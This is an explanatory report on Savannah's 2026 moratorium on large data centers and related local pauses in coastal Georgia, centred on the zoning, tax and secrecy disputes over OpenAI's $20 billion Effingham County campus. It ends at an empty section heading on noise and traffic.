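# Savannah's 2026 moratorium on large data centers and the restrictions of other coastal Georgia governments

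## Who controls data center development in coastal Georgia

On 27 August 2026, Savannah's city council voted unanimously to stop taking applications for large data centers for 155 days. Two days before the vote, *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown?* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reported that Bloomingdale, Garden City, Bulloch County and Camden County already had temporary bans. More local governments followed in the autumn. Much of the urgency began on 22 July, when OpenAI announced a $20 billion data center campus in Effingham County, about half an hour's drive from downtown Savannah.

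Each of these governments acted independently and only within its own borders. Georgia's legislature has set no statewide limit on where a data center may go. Whether a developer can build at a given address therefore depends mostly on which city or county it is in and what the local zoning code allowed there when the developer proposed the project.

### Data centers and the 10-megawatt line

A data center is a building or campus used mainly to house computer servers and the cooling and power equipment they need. The Statesboro Herald (2026) reports that data centers range from 5,000 to more than 500,000 square feet.

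Artificial intelligence has made the largest data centers much larger. Training a large AI model takes many thousands of specialized processors working together. These chips draw far more power than those in an ordinary web server and work best close together because they constantly exchange results. Serving the finished model to millions of users takes more of the same hardware. OpenAI's Effingham campus would cover 4 million square feet.

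Floor area is a poor guide to the burden on the grid, so planners also measure data centers by electrical load, in megawatts (MW). Savannah set its threshold at 10 MW, based on what a facility is designed to draw. Actual use can be lower. *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*, from the office of U.S. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia, says OpenAI's Effingham campus will require 3.2 gigawatts (3,200 MW), which is 320 times the Savannah threshold. Warnock's office equates that load with the power for 2.3 million homes, or about 1.4 kilowatts per home on average. At that rate, 10 MW would supply roughly 7,200 homes.

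The main attraction of data centers for a county government is property tax. The Statesboro Herald cites an analysis for the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, which estimated that the average data center project in the state is worth close to $2.3 billion and yields nearly $28 million a year in property tax. The projects bring few jobs. David Bennett, who chairs the Bulloch County commission, estimated about 50 full-time workers per facility, and sometimes fewer. He also saw this as a benefit, because a small workforce puts little strain on schools and roads. He worried about what would happen in fifteen years if the technology were obsolete and the owner left.

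### City limits and unincorporated land

Interstate 95 runs the length of the Georgia coast, from the South Carolina line near Savannah to the Florida line south of Kingsland. Most of the places in this report lie along it or a short drive inland.

| County | Where it lies | Cities with their own land-use rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chatham | Coast, at the South Carolina line | Savannah, Garden City, Bloomingdale, Port Wentworth, Pooler |
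| Effingham | Inland, northwest of Savannah | Rincon, Guyton |
| Bulloch | Farther inland, west of Effingham | Statesboro |
| Bryan and Liberty | Coast, south of Chatham | Richmond Hill, Riceboro |
| Wayne | Inland, southwest of Savannah | Jesup |
| Glynn | Coast, toward the south | Brunswick |
| Camden | Coast, at the Florida line | Kingsland |

A city's land-use rules apply only within the city limits, and a county's apply only in the unincorporated area, meaning the land outside every city. The title of Savannah's ordinance confines it to the city's "corporate limits". Chatham County drafted its own pause in September, which would halt permits only outside those limits, according to *Chatham County, Georgia just moved to freeze new large-scale data centers* (Direct Message News, 2026). The unincorporated area and each city in the county therefore have separate data center policies, and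 a developer turned away by one government can try another. Savannah's council also could not restrict the OpenAI site, which is in a different county.

A city can also change the boundaries by annexing adjoining land at the owner's request, which moves the land from the county's zoning to the city's. Something like this happened in Monroe County, in central Georgia, which adopted a moratorium in December 2025 after residents objected to very large proposals. According to *Georgia Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory of local pauses, one of the projects at issue, the Forsyth Technology Campus, is now inside the City of Forsyth. The county's moratorium does not apply there. The January 2026 moratorium in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta, covered annexation requests as well as rezonings and site plans.

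In the spring of 2026, leaders in Bryan, Bulloch, Effingham and Liberty counties told the Statesboro Herald that they had no formal proposals for data centers. Liberty had received one inquiry, for Riceboro, a couple of years earlier, but it did not advance, and the county's planning director thought the county's water restrictions made it a poor site. By late October, cities in all four counties were receiving inquiries, some for the first time, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Southeast Georgia confronts data center wave* (2026).

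### By right, by permission, or not at all

A zoning ordinance divides a city or county into districts and lists the uses each district allows.

If the code lists data centers as a permitted use in a district, a landowner there can build one by right. Staff check the plans against the code and issue a permit if they comply, without a public hearing or a vote on the project. Effingham County's code allows data centers by right in its heavy industrial district. Residents who learn of a by-right project may find that the decision they wanted to influence was made years earlier, when the local government wrote the code.

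If the zoning code makes data centers a special use, officials must review and approve each project before it can proceed, and they can attach conditions. Social Circle, a small city east of Atlanta, now requires a special-use permit even in its industrial zones, along with impact studies, screening and noise standards. Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, suggested a special-use rule for his city before the August vote.

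If the land is in the wrong district, the developer needs a rezoning, which changes the zoning category of the site itself. The city council or county commission decides rezonings, and these are the requests elected officials have the most freedom to refuse. The largest recent example is Project Sail, a proposal for about 900 MW on 829 acres in Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta. In April 2026, the county commission voted three to two to move the land from a rural conservation district to an industrial one, with 17 conditions.

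Many codes predate the industry and do not mention data centers, and officials have interpreted the omission differently. Bryan County's commission chairman, Carter Infinger, believed the existing ordinances already kept data centers out. When a resident asked for a moratorium in April, he said there was "nothing to put a moratorium on." Bulloch County's code did not list data centers as a permitted or conditional use either, but its commissioners adopted a pause in February to decide whether to prohibit or regulate them. Bulloch's approach is more cautious, because an explicit rule leaves a developer less room to argue that a data center is a warehouse, an office or another use the code allows.

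A moratorium temporarily bars a government from accepting, processing or approving applications, but it does not change these categories. When it expires, the old code applies again unless the government has replaced it, so a county that allowed data centers by right and did not change its code would allow them by right again. Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, a coastal conservation group, told Van Brimmer that the pause is worth having only if governments use it to write stronger laws.

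What they write varies a great deal. Athens-Clarke County let its moratorium give way in April 2026 to rules that allow data centers in heavy industrial zones, subject to tighter review and closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of constantly drawing more. Fayetteville went the other way. Its council adopted a 90-day pause on 29 January 2026 and had replaced it by 5 March with an ordinance that prohibits new data centers in every zoning district in the city. That is a ban: it has no expiry date, and only a new ordinance can lift it. Coweta County may end up with one by another route. Its voters decide in January 2027 whether to overturn the Project Sail rezoning and prohibit further data centers throughout the county, as White-Stevens (2026) explains in *Will Coweta Outlaw All Data Centers?*

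A pause can become hard to distinguish from a ban when governments extend it. DeKalb County, in metro Atlanta, began a 100-day moratorium in June 2025. A year later it had extended the moratorium to 30 September 2026, according to *Freeze, Study, Regulate, Repeat* (2026), an overview by the law firm Thompson Hine. Marietta's council voted in November to keep its moratorium through the end of 2027, WSB-TV reported in *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026). Decatur County, in the state's southwest corner, set no end date for its moratorium.

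Pausing development first gives local governments time to make permanent zoning changes, which in Georgia require public notice and a hearing. Jones County, for example, adopted data center amendments in September 2025 but had to rescind them and start over because of defects in the notice.

### What the state controls

Local governments control land use, while decisions about electricity fall to the elected Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates Georgia Power, the state's largest utility. In December 2025 the commission approved an expansion of nearly 10 GW for the company, with 80% of the output meant for current and future data centers. It also lets Georgia Power hold large new data centers to contracts of at least 15 years, so that other customers do not pay for plants built for a data center that leaves. Commissioner Peter Hubbard has said that a customer can get out of its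 contract with about four years of payments.

The legislature controls the tax breaks. Georgia exempts data center equipment from sales tax. A state report put the cost of the exemption at $2.5 billion for 2026. Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, protected the exemption with a veto in 2024.

The legislature could also override local zoning, and two groups of representatives proposed this in 2026. *House Bill 1012* (2026), led by Ruwa Romman, a Democrat from Duluth, would have barred all counties and cities from issuing permits for data center construction until 1 March 2027. *House Bill 1059* (2026), led by Derrick Jackson, a Democrat from Tyrone, would have imposed the ban from July 2026 to the end of 2028 and created a 14-member commission to study the industry, with a report due in October 2029, nine months after the ban would have ended. Both bills exempted permits issued before 1 July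 2026. Neither had a size threshold, so both would have applied to small server facilities as well as gigawatt campuses.

Georgia's constitution gives zoning power directly to counties and cities, which is probably why both bills cite a separate clause that lets the legislature restrict land use to protect natural resources, the environment and "vital areas". Both bills failed, so no court had to test that reasoning. *House Bill 1012* got no further than its second reading in the House on 28 January, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026). Axios's *Data center fight hits Georgia politics* (2026) lists both moratoriums among roughly 20 data center measures that failed in the session.

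The findings at the head of *House Bill 1059* put the number of data centers in Georgia at approximately 93, operating or planned. Other published counts are much higher:

- Datacenters.com, a marketing firm, has about 160, active and planned together.
- The USA Data Center Map has 201, as The Georgia Virtue reported in *Georgia lawmakers greenlight data center bill*.
- A July release from Warnock's office, *Warnock Calls for Community Protections from Data Centers*, has 230 facilities across the state.

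Including planned projects cannot explain the spread, since the two lowest figures include them. More likely, the compilers define a data center differently, as a building, a campus, or a few rented rooms of servers. The rankings also conflict, with Datacenters.com placing Georgia second only to Northern Virginia and Warnock's office placing it sixth in the nation. These totals are a poor measure of electricity demand, because the OpenAI campus would add one to the count, just as a 10 MW building would.

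With no state law, more local governments imposed their own pauses. *Wave of data center ordinances sweep through Ga. counties*, by the state's public broadcaster, GPB, counted eight between March and October 2025. *Georgia Moratoria* listed 24 at the end of April 2026 and classed 14 as still in force, though its detailed entries leave three of those (Lamar, Monroe and Pike counties) unconfirmed. About 40 other local governments had imposed one by the time Savannah voted, according to Magtoto's *Savannah puts data centers on ice* (2026), which draws on a Georgia Tech tracker. GatherGov, a company that searches local government meeting records, put the national total at 632 jurisdictions on 10 September, according to Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026).

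The Georgia figures measure slightly different things. The Georgia Tech number covers governments that "have approved some form of moratorium", according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), and some of those pauses may since have expired or been replaced by permanent rules. Pauses have become more common by any count, but most of Georgia's 159 counties and more than 500 cities do not have one.

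On 28 August, the day after Savannah's vote, U.S. Senator Raphael Warnock visited the OpenAI site, met residents and called for a statewide moratorium on data center construction. Under his proposal, a project could go ahead only if it raised no one's water or electric bills, received no "sweetheart" tax deal, involved no nondisclosure agreements, caused no air or water pollution, and left no ambiguity about noise and light. The condition on bills would be hard to certify in advance because rates depend on later decisions by the Public Service Commission. As a U.S. senator, Warnock has no vote in Georgia's legislature and no say over local zoning, so he was appealing to people who do.

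Kemp answered that a statewide pause would take the decision away from local communities, FOX 5 Atlanta reported in *Warnock, Kemp clash over Georgia data center boom*. That fairly describes the two failed bills, which would have bound even the counties that wanted a data center. His argument is a weaker answer to the people Warnock had met in Effingham. Local control had not given them a vote on the campus, because the county's code already allowed it by right and officials had signed nondisclosure agreements while they negotiated.

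Kemp leaves office in January. His successor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat and former mayor of Atlanta, campaigned on a statewide pause on data center construction. In a speech to legislators on 6 December, she promised an executive order suspending tax incentives for data centers and said she would ask lawmakers to repeal the sales tax exemption. She did not mention the construction pause, but her aides say she remains committed to it (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026, *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms' first big test*). Lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland doubt that a governor could impose one by executive action alone. They think a temporary or narrower pause is more feasible, particularly with the legislature's help. The legislative session opens on 11 January 2027, with Republicans in control of the Senate.

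## OpenAI's project in Effingham County and the study in Jesup

Effingham County adopted the zoning that allows OpenAI's campus about a year before the company first made contact. The county's population doubled between 2000 and 2025, and warehouses and small factories spread along the road to the port of Savannah, but the zoning code still suited a place that was mostly farmland. Officials began modernizing the code in 2024, and late that year they added a ten-page table of what owners could build by right that included data centers. Hardly anyone noticed, as Van Brimmer recounts in *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026). The Current's *$20 billion OpenAI data center to open in Effingham County* (2026) dates the listing later, to within a year of the July 2026 announcement. The date could matter because opponents have since challenged the zoning in court.

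The site is about 1,400 acres in the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub, an existing industrial park near Rincon. It was already zoned for heavy and light industry, so OpenAI did not need a rezoning.

### Nine months of private talks

Georgia Power treats data centers as a way to raise its earnings, and its representatives were briefing county governments about them by February 2025. At the Effingham commissioners' retreat that October, one of them presented hypothetical revenue figures for the county. On 30 October, the utility arranged the first meeting between OpenAI and the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority, the public body that recruits employers and can offer them tax breaks. The Current's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on more than 150 pages of records that the news site obtained through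 12 requests.

OpenAI negotiated taxes with the development authority, electricity with Georgia Power, and land with Broe Real Estate, which controlled the site, all at the same time. The project needed all three agreements, but county officials took no part in the talks on power and land.

OpenAI was considering several locations and insisted that Effingham officials sign nondisclosure agreements. Brandt Herndon, the authority's chief executive, told Van Brimmer that about 75% of the projects he handles involve one. The agreements help a company bargain by keeping rival sites from comparing offers, and land prices can jump when word gets out. Usually a rezoning application makes the project public while officials can still refuse it, but Effingham's by-right zoning had removed that step.

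The agreements explain only part of the silence. By March, the school superintendent and some county commissioners knew about the talks but were not bound by an agreement. Commissioner Roger Burdette, whose district includes the site, told The Current that officials in his position kept quiet because they did not want to scare OpenAI away. The commissioners were also free to discuss data centers in general. County Manager Tim Callanan says a public discussion was unnecessary because Effingham's industrial zoning was already stronger than other counties'.

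When residents asked at a town hall in Rincon on 21 April, Herndon said the authority was not actively considering a data center and had no concrete proposals. He had been talking with OpenAI several times a week since early in the year. Burdette later explained that the company had given the county nothing in writing until very recently, according to The Current's *As Effingham County data center plan advances, next step is state evaluation* (2026). The statement about proposals may therefore have been literally true, but the claim that the authority was not actively considering a data center is much harder to defend.

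In July the deal came together quickly:

- On 13 July, OpenAI released Herndon from his nondisclosure agreement.
- On 15 July, OpenAI and Georgia Power sent a draft power contract of about 100 pages to the state's Public Service Commission.
- On 21 July, the development authority voted unanimously for a 26-page memorandum of understanding with Octans GA LLC, an OpenAI affiliate.
- On 22 July, OpenAI and the county announced the project, under the name Project Camellia.

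The authority would normally have met that Thursday, but two people familiar with the planning told The Current that OpenAI chose the Tuesday. The authority emailed notice to seven people three business days ahead and called the data center "Project Gateway" in the agenda. One recipient was the editor of the county's weekly newspaper, whose next issue was due the day after the vote. The authority also posted a notice on its building, but not on its website. Three OpenAI delegates attended, but no one from the general public did. Herndon maintains that the authority's meetings comply with state law and that few people ever come.

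### What OpenAI promises and what its contract requires

The campus would have four buildings totaling 4 million square feet. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) says Georgia Power will deliver the 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032. The memorandum commits OpenAI to invest $4 billion in each of five construction phases from 2028 to 2034, for the advertised total of $20 billion.

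OpenAI says the project will not raise residents' electricity rates. It promises to pay the full cost of the infrastructure and service it needs, and says state rules forbid passing those costs to existing customers. It also says the campus will use less power when demand is high, before shortages affect households. That would help because a utility has to build enough capacity for its busiest hours. But the terms of the power contract are not public, so outsiders cannot check what it requires. The Current reported that the Public Service Commission could review the contract but not veto it, while the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI data center moves forward* says the commission approved it. OpenAI's promise about rates also depends on how long it stays, since a large customer can leave after paying for about four years, according to Commissioner Peter Hubbard.

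OpenAI says it will use closed-loop cooling, which it compares to a car radiator. It says the continuing demand for water would come from restrooms, kitchens, cleaning and maintenance, and would resemble that of an office building with the same number of workers. Residents are not convinced. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham residents press commissioners over OpenAI data center* reports that at a county workshop in August, a speaker named Lak gave commissioners a packet of research and argued that OpenAI should have studied the local aquifer before choosing the site. OpenAI's comparison with an office building covers only water used on the campus. *Google plans coastal Georgia data center near contested OpenAI project* (Van Brimmer and Kovac, 2026) reports that the water available for power generation draws data centers to the Savannah River valley. The project could increase the region's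 water use considerably even if OpenAI is right about the campus.

There is little evidence about noise. In May, Effingham officials visited OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and reported less noise than they had expected. Callanan recalled that people there did not have to yell to hear each other. However, one of the buildings the officials walked through was inactive. In November, Burdette, who had defended the project in July, was still asking for clearer assurances about noise.

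The job figures differ between documents. On its page, OpenAI promises "thousands of construction and permanent on-site jobs," without separating the two. The AJC's *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center* (2026) gives a projection of 400 employees at opening in 2028 and 1,000 by 2032. The memorandum requires 80 jobs in each of the five phases, or 400 in all, so the other 600 are only a forecast. Even 400 is a lot by industry standards.

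OpenAI has promised to be the county's largest taxpayer, even though it will pay half the normal property tax on its buildings and equipment for 15 years, at rates fixed at their 2026 level. Herndon expects about $870 million over that period, an average of $58 million a year. Georgia Power, the largest taxpayer in 2025, paid $7 million. County leaders say the money could eliminate county property taxes on owner-occupied homes, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*.

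The tax deal lets OpenAI hire its own appraiser to value the property, subject to county approval, and the $870 million depends on those valuations. The deal's formula also keeps the campus off the county's official list of taxable property. Because Georgia gives extra money to school districts whose tax base is small for their number of students, leaving the campus off the list lets Effingham's schools collect payments from OpenAI without losing their state grant. This helped win over the superintendent, who was skeptical at first.

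Fixed rates can also keep the company from benefiting when tax rates fall. In August, the school board cut its rate for local property owners from 18.45 to 16.45 mills (a mill is $1 of tax per $1,000 of assessed value). The county and the development authority would cover the gap with about $9 million. OpenAI's payments to the schools would still use a rate of 18.018 mills, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham industrial authority approves OpenAI tax relief*. But with the 50% discount, OpenAI would pay much less than a homeowner per dollar of assessed value.

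Outside the tax deal, OpenAI has promised $80 million in community benefits over the life of the project, up from $20 million before the last days of the negotiations. This promise does not appear in the memorandum. OpenAI has also offered up to $71 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool, at $100 per eligible Georgia student. It says it will write its commitments into a "Georgia Community Compact" after consulting residents, and will publish an independent audit every year. Unless the compact is enforceable, the county could do little if an audit showed that OpenAI had broken a promise.

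OpenAI presented all this as a model of early engagement, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). On its page, published the day after the authority's vote, the company wrote that "showing up early is the right way to build trust." Construction was still months away, so residents could influence how OpenAI spent the community money or screened the buildings, but the county had already made its main commitments.

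### Opposition and three lawsuits

More than 100 people protested outside OpenAI's open house on 23 July. Inside, residents said they felt blindsided and asked why there had been no public meetings or votes, according to the Coastal Courier's *Open AI comes to Effingham* (2026). Burdette said he had not expected so much misinformation. Residents began circulating petitions and requesting public records, and several vowed to sue. At the next commission meeting they filled the chamber and an overflow room, although the data center was not on the agenda.

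The commissioners responded with a special workshop on Saturday, 29 August, the day after Senator Warnock's visit. About 70 people came to the chamber, and at times more than 100 watched online. Almost everyone who attended opposed the project, according to The Current's *OpenAI data center sparks intense debate at Effingham County meeting* (2026). Turnout is a poor measure of opinion among the county's 75,000 people, since opponents have more reason to give up a Saturday, but nobody had asked the other residents for their views. John Smith, who lives across the street from the site and helps lead the nonprofit Protect Effingham Alliance, was among those seeking a moratorium.

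Opponents had already been searching old versions of the zoning code for procedural mistakes. They have since filed three lawsuits.

Residents filed the first lawsuit in early September, asking the court to declare the data center zoning at the site invalid (Lee, 2026, *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center*). This is probably the most dangerous of the three lawsuits for OpenAI, because that zoning gives the company the right to build there without a rezoning. If the court struck it down, the county might have to hold the public process that residents missed.

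The second lawsuit, filed on 21 September, is against the development authority and involves the conservation group One Hundred Miles and the Southern Environmental Law Center. The plaintiffs accuse the authority of breaking open-government laws and want a judge to void key parts of the deal, according to Lee's *New lawsuit alleges unfair secrecy around Effingham data center* (2026). In late October they asked for a ruling without a trial, the Effingham Herald reported in *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled yet. The short notice for the July meeting gives the plaintiffs a concrete argument. But if they win on notice alone, the authority could presumably give proper notice of a new meeting and approve the same terms, so the suit may delay the project without stopping it.

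In the third lawsuit, filed by 9 November, three residents accuse OpenAI and local officials of fraud and civil racketeering, according to the Effingham Herald's *Third Project Camellia Lawsuit Alleges Racketeering* (2026). The residents are seeking money, so winning would not by itself halt construction.

Krugman (2026) notes in *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center* that residents' worries about the environment and electricity bills also motivated the litigation. But the two September suits are mainly about whether officials followed the rules. A court could find that they did without deciding whether the campus is good for the county.

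### The site plan and the county's delayed moratorium

OpenAI still needed the commissioners to approve its site plan, which shows how the buildings will fit on the land. Lak had urged them at the August workshop to refuse it, but they had limited discretion to do that because the zoning code already allowed a data center there.

Before the vote, the Coastal Regional Commission, a planning body for the area's local governments, had to finish a report on the project's effects on traffic, the environment and public services. The report recommends ways to reduce those effects. Callanan said the report was the last thing the county needed before it could act on the plan.

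The commissioners took up the plan on Election Day, 3 November. Burdette, who had a challenger on the ballot, said he could not support it without clearer assurances about noise and safety, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). OpenAI's representative replied that the plan was preliminary and the engineering details would come later. The commissioners voted unanimously to wait two weeks.

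On 17 November the Effingham County commissioners approved OpenAI's site plan, again unanimously, as protesters held up signs. At the same meeting they postponed a moratorium on future data centers until January, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026). Focal News' *Effingham County Commission Approves Preliminary Site Plan* (2026) reports that the vote to postpone was four to one and that the commissioners wanted to hear from the county's cities and give their attorneys time to refine the wording.

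Effingham has discussed a pause for more than four months without adopting one. The idea first came up in early August, before Savannah's council voted on its own moratorium. The commissioners are also considering a proposal to make data centers a conditional use, which would require a public review of each new project. Residents had asked for that in October. Until the county adopts either measure, another developer could use the same by-right zoning that OpenAI used.

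The commissioners said on 17 November that they were unaware of any additional data center plans. Less than three weeks later, Google confirmed that it had bought 800 acres for a data center in the Georgia International Rail Park, five miles north of OpenAI's site. A county moratorium would not have stopped the project, because the land is inside Rincon, where the city's zoning rule applies. The purchase supports the commissioners' case for consulting the cities first.

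As of early December 2026, Project Camellia is going ahead. OpenAI has paid $773.6 million for the land, about $550,000 an acre, according to records cited in the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* (2026). OpenAI still needs more county approvals before it can build, including one for its detailed development plan. Van Brimmer and Kovac report that construction should begin early in 2027. The moratorium due back before the commissioners in January concerns future data centers and is not meant to stop Project Camellia.

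### Jesup, and why a neighbor's moratorium cannot help

On 12 August, three weeks after the Effingham announcement, officials unveiled a feasibility study for a second possible data center farther down the coast in Jesup, the seat of Wayne County, about 90 minutes from Savannah. After that, people elsewhere on the coast could no longer treat OpenAI's choice of Effingham as an isolated case. Van Brimmer credits the study with adding momentum to the region's push for moratoriums.

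The Jesup proposal was at a much earlier stage than OpenAI's. A feasibility study examines whether a site could support a project and does not authorize construction. Jesup's mayor told the television station WJCL that the data center was not a done deal. It is unclear what the city has decided since.

Each government's land-use rules apply only within its own borders, so a pause adopted elsewhere cannot block either project. Rincon is a few miles from OpenAI's campus, but its council has no vote on the project. The decision in Jesup belongs to the city if the site is within city limits, and otherwise to Wayne County.

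A large campus also affects neighboring communities, which may share an aquifer, a highway or a power grid with it but get none of its property tax. The Coastal Regional Commission's report was the only formal step in the Effingham process that looked at the wider region. Its recommendations on traffic and the environment do not give neighboring governments a veto.

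## How Savannah came to adopt its moratorium

Savannah adopted a citywide moratorium 26 days after Mayor Van Johnson said the city needed stronger zoning rules for data centers. Johnson made the remarks, which Van Brimmer reported, at the Georgia Democratic Convention in Savannah on 1 August 2026, ten days after OpenAI announced its campus in Effingham County. He thought one solution might be to make data centers a special use, so that the local planning commission and the city council would review each proposal.

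When Public Service Commissioner Peter Hubbard asked the party convention who was concerned about the unchecked growth of data centers, nearly all of the thousand or so people in the ballroom raised a hand, according to The Current's *Tuesday, Aug. 4, 2026*. A party convention is a friendly audience for that question. But The Current also found as many Republicans as Democrats among the opponents of the Effingham project, so a council member probably risked little by voting for a pause.

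A special-use rule would have prevented a repeat of what happened in Effingham, where the zoning code let OpenAI build without a public vote. The conservation group Ogeechee Riverkeeper recommends that communities adopt the same rule, and a moratorium to give them time to write it, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Riverkeeper: communities should require special use permits, limits for data centers*.

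The staff proposal came from the city's Planning and Urban Design Department, headed by Bridget Lidy. The agenda entry, *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026), recommended approving a 155-day pause with an option to extend it. City staff would use the time to study what large data centers need and what rules should govern them.

Georgia law requires a city to advertise a zoning hearing at least 15 days ahead. If Savannah met that deadline, it had published its notice by 12 August, the day officials in Jesup unveiled their feasibility study. The Jesup news probably did not prompt the moratorium, but it may have helped the measure pass.

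### The hearing and vote on 27 August

The council held the public hearing on the ordinance and adopted it at the same meeting, which began at 2 p.m. on 27 August. The hearing was item 17 of 61 on the City of Savannah's *City Council Regular Meeting Agenda* (2026), and adoption was item 27. The agenda listed the ordinance among those due for both their first and second readings that day. Residents could comment on the ordinance only during its hearing, and the council asked speakers to keep to two minutes.

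Johnson told the council that Savannah had to set its own rules "before the market sets it for us." He wanted to know how data centers would affect the electrical grid, water, infrastructure, land use, neighborhoods and taxpayers, and "whether the economic benefits are worth it over long-term impacts," according to The Current's *Tuesday, Sept. 1, 2026*. The council, which consists of the mayor and eight aldermen, then voted unanimously for the moratorium. The Current's accounts of the meeting quote only Johnson, so it is unclear who spoke at the hearing or whether anyone opposed the ordinance.

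Savannah's process was still far more open than Effingham's. Savannah's agenda described the measure in full and included the ordinance's text with the public hearing entry, whereas Effingham's development authority had listed a $20 billion campus as "Project Gateway." However, Savannah's council held the hearing and the vote on the same afternoon, which left it little time to change the measure in response to residents' comments.

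### How much interest developers had shown

City officials gave different accounts of how many data center developers were interested in Savannah:

- Before the vote, Trip Tollison of the Savannah Economic Development Authority told Van Brimmer that no large-scale developer had shown interest. Smaller operators had looked into turning empty buildings into server farms.
- In the ordinance, the council cited "increased interest" from developers who wanted to convert warehouses and industrial buildings of at least 200,000 square feet.
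- At the meeting, Johnson argued for acting before any interested parties came forward, according to The Savannahian's *Data center moratorium headlines marathon meeting*.
- After the vote, the city's press office said a larger data center had already approached the city, The Current reported.

These accounts may be compatible. A developer can approach city hall without going through the development authority, and the press office did not say what size it meant by "larger". An approach is also much less than an application, and no developer had yet filed an application for a large data center. But the council's reference to buildings of 200,000 square feet is hard to reconcile with Tollison's description of small operators, unless those operators wanted only part of a building.

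According to the city's press office, Savannah had accepted a permit for one small data center, of less than 25,000 square feet, and a permit for another small project was pending. Developers were therefore already pursuing projects under the existing code, even though it had no category or standards for large data centers.

Such a gap leaves staff to fit a data center into another category. Birmingham, Alabama, for example, classified data centers as a type of office before it considered its own pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Birmingham Vote on Data Center Pause Highlights Search for Rules*.

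A small building can also draw a lot of power, so floor area alone does not show whether a project falls below Savannah's 10 MW threshold. OpenAI's Effingham campus would average about 800 watts per square foot, based on its 3.2 GW load and 4 million square feet of floor. At that density, a 25,000-square-foot building would draw 20 MW, twice the threshold. Most small data centers use much less power per square foot than a campus built for AI, so both of the small projects in Savannah may well fall below 10 MW.

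### Empty warehouses, a paper mill and a chemical site

Savannah had several million square feet of vacant warehouse space when the council voted. Warehouses had spread through the area to serve the port, and a data center developer could save time by converting one instead of constructing a new building. At the power density of OpenAI's campus, a 200,000-square-foot warehouse could hold equipment that draws 160 MW, if Georgia Power could supply the electricity.

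Van Brimmer also pointed to two closed industrial sites. International Paper closed its riverfront mill in 2025, and the 735-acre property is for sale. It is nearly as large as the site of Project Sail, the 900 MW proposal in Coweta County. The SeaPoint Industrial Terminal, a former chemical plant site, covers another 226 acres. Old industrial sites like these can appeal to data center developers because they often have suitable zoning and heavy-duty utility connections. They are also big enough for new construction, so a rule that covered only warehouse conversions would not have applied to new data centers built there.

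The council's second stated reason for restricting conversions was to keep industrial buildings available for other employers. That argument is strongest for a warehouse whose tenant a data center could outbid, and weaker for a building that has stood empty for years. The council applied the pause to both, partly because an owner could otherwise empty a building to qualify for an exemption. Vacancies also rise and fall with trade through the port, while a data center would probably occupy a building for decades.

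### Water

In the *Savannah Data Center Moratorium Ordinance*, the council found that large data centers often need "millions of gallons of water daily" for cooling. That can be true of a very large campus, but a rough calculation shows that the figure is far too high for a data center near the 10 MW threshold.

Almost all the electricity that a data center uses ends up as heat. Some cooling systems remove the heat by evaporating water, and each gallon that evaporates carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours. A 10 MW data center running at full load for a day produces 240,000 kilowatt-hours of heat, so it would evaporate about 95,000 gallons. Operators also have to flush out some water before minerals build up in it, which might bring the total to 125,000 gallons, about as much as 400 typical American households use in a day.

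| Load, all cooled by evaporation | Approximate water use per day |
|---|---|
| 10 MW (Savannah's threshold) | 125,000 gallons |
| 80 MW | 1 million gallons |
| 160 MW (a 200,000-square-foot warehouse at OpenAI's density) | 2 million gallons |

A data center would therefore use "millions" of gallons a day only if it were at least 16 times the threshold size and relied entirely on evaporation for cooling. One with closed-loop cooling that releases heat through fans would use very little water at any size. Savannah's threshold is based on electricity use, which is a poor guide to water use unless the city also knows the cooling design.

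Savannah is already paying to expand its water and sewer system. The council authorized up to $357.5 million in water and sewer bonds over three years, partly to add capacity, and customers face rate increases averaging about 7% a year through 2029, according to Savannah Agenda, a local news site. A large data center could use up the added capacity sooner than planned, but its water bills could help repay the debt. The effect on other customers depends on what the city charges a data center to connect and how much water it reserves for one.

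The council said that infrastructure capacity assessments, utility service reports and planning analysis supported its moratorium, but the only document attached to either agenda item was the ordinance. Residents who read the agenda could not see how much spare water the city had or how much a data center would use.

### Electricity

The council found that large data centers need their own substations and upgraded transmission lines, and that this may make service less reliable for existing customers. The claim about dedicated equipment is reasonable even for data centers near the threshold, because a typical neighborhood distribution line can carry only roughly 10 MW and a customer of that size generally needs its own equipment. The effect on reliability is less certain. New equipment can strengthen the local grid if the utility builds it before the load arrives, but the load can strain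 the grid if construction falls behind.

Savannah's moratorium can do little about the regional grid. OpenAI's campus will draw its power from the same utility whatever Savannah decides, and the council expressly left utility regulation to the Public Service Commission.

In August, the commission approved the contract between Georgia Power and OpenAI with terms meant to protect households and small businesses from the project's financial risks, according to The Current's *Sunday Solutions* (2026). The commission's staff also obtained a promise that a synopsis of the redacted contract would become public. The protections concern who pays for the equipment. City staff will still need Georgia Power's data to determine whether a particular Savannah substation could handle a converted warehouse.

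### Noise, diesel exhaust, heat and traffic

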